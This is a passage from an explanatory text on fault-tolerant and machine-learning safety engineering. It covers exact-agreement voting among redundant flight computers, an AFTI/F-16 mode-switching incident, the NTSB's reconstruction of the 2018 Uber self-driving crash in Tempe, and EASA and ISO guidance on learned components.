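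Even a correct vote fixes only one switch, and flight control software contains many. Mackall recommended giving all the computers the same sensor values. In the method Rushby describes, the computers run in step and exchange their readings before they calculate anything. Suppose the threshold is 170 knots and the computers read 169.2, 170.4 and 171.1. If each used only its own reading, they would reach different answers. After the exchange, each computer has all three values and can select the middle one, 170.4, so they all reach the same answer. Because they run the same program on the same values, they also agree at every later threshold.

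Their outputs should then be identical, so a vote can require an exact match and treat any difference as a fault. This avoids the difficult question of how large a difference to allow. The comparison has no intermediate cases, just as the yard has no obstacles at intermediate distances.

The exchange must also work when a computer is faulty. A faulty computer A might send 169 to computer B and 171 to computer C. If B and C compare the values they received, B cannot determine whether A sent two different values or C is reporting A's value incorrectly. With a fourth computer, B can resolve this by majority vote. Rushby states that the system needs four computers to tolerate one fault of this kind and seven to tolerate two. A simple majority vote on the outputs would need only three and five, but it works only if the working computers already have the same inputs.

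The computers must also agree on the values they carry forward from one cycle to the next. On flight 44, the integrators kept the three computers in disagreement after their readings differed. Hysteresis can have the same effect if each computer applies it independently, because one may store "left" while another stores "right". In Rushby's model, the computers vote on selected stored values and replace their copies with the majority value, which also repairs values corrupted by a brief fault.

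Even when the computers agree, their answer still jumps at the threshold. If the middle reading rises from 169.9 to 170.1 knots, they all change their answer together. The method also requires digital readings, so the converters and synchronisers must have settled first, which they very rarely fail to do.

A mode that all the computers share can still change too often. On the AFTI/F-16's 15th flight, a fault in the weapons management system made it request a change of flight control mode 50 times per second. The flight control system changed mode five times per second. Each mode held the control surfaces in slightly different positions, so the pilot felt what seemed like rough air. Later analysis found that if the pilot had been manoeuvring, the differences between modes would have looked like failures and disabled all three computers.

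### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second), with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

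| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
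| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its class and its previous positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the previous positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as an object with no history.

"Other" was the class for unknown objects, so it worked like a reported abstention. As a fallback, the system treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path, which is unsafe for anything that moves.

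Hysteresis in the classification alone would not have prevented the crash. Even when the class stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software predicted that the object would travel along its lane with the traffic. It never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

These predictions used up the time available for braking. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first classified her as a bicycle. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. When the system predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres were left.

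Even then, the car did not brake for the predicted collision. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe.

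The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and the NTSB named her resulting failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the car's original collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

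The crash was a failure of design. The theorem implies that a classifier's answer must jump somewhere, but a designer need not discard past positions after a jump, treat unknown objects as stationary or delay braking. The pedestrian's position changed gradually, and a program can estimate an object's speed and direction from a series of positions without knowing what the object is. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

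### What current guidance requires

Regulators are still developing rules for learned components in aircraft. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper describes what the agency is likely to expect from applicants, but it is not binding.

Much of the paper's advice on uncertain inputs concerns conditions that a component's designers did not plan for. The system should monitor its inputs for such conditions and have other functions that keep the aircraft safe when they occur. If the whole system is outside its intended conditions, it should alert people, who then follow set procedures. The paper notes that monitoring may be simple with only a few input values but is much harder with images. For images, it suggests a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

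Detecting unfamiliar inputs does not solve the problem of thresholds. A distance of 20 metres is an ordinary input for the brake monitor, so the detector would not flag it, even though a small sensor error there can change the monitor's answer. The detector also has its own threshold between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The paper's distinction between two sources of uncertainty is more relevant to thresholds. One is a lack of knowledge, which more training data can reduce, and the other is randomness in the data itself, such as sensor noise. Applicants should reduce this randomness as far as practical and assess its effects on the whole system. For the brake monitor, this would mean checking what the vehicle does when sensor noise changes the monitor's output. The paper also notes that a learned component may be able to estimate its own uncertainty, and a monitoring function could use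 the estimate.

When a safety assessment needs numbers, applicants should estimate the probability of each kind of failure conservatively. By contrast, engineers do not calculate a failure rate for ordinary aviation software. They control its errors through the development process and treat only hardware as failing at random.

Testing alone can support only modest claims about failure rates. If a component passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Rushby cites a requirement that catastrophic failures of passenger aircraft occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Demonstrating this by testing alone would require about 3 billion hours without a failure.

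EASA initially accepts learned components only in less critical roles. For aircraft systems, it excludes them from the two levels that require the most rigorous development. EASA explains that there is little operating experience with its guidance and no agreed way yet to meet some of the objectives for the most critical systems.

These provisions require the system as a whole to behave safely and leave the method to the designer, so none of them requires a component to abstain or randomise. A reported abstention could be a useful signal to a monitor or fallback function. A deterministic threshold could also be acceptable if both actions are safe near it. A designer who randomised would have to include the chance of an unsafe draw in the estimated failure probability.

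The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, in 2024. The document gives manufacturers a framework for deriving a learned component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, and covers system architecture, training data, testing and monitoring after release.

EASA's guidance is changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, the method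 used to train the obstacle-avoiding controllers in the previous examples, and more highly automated operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.
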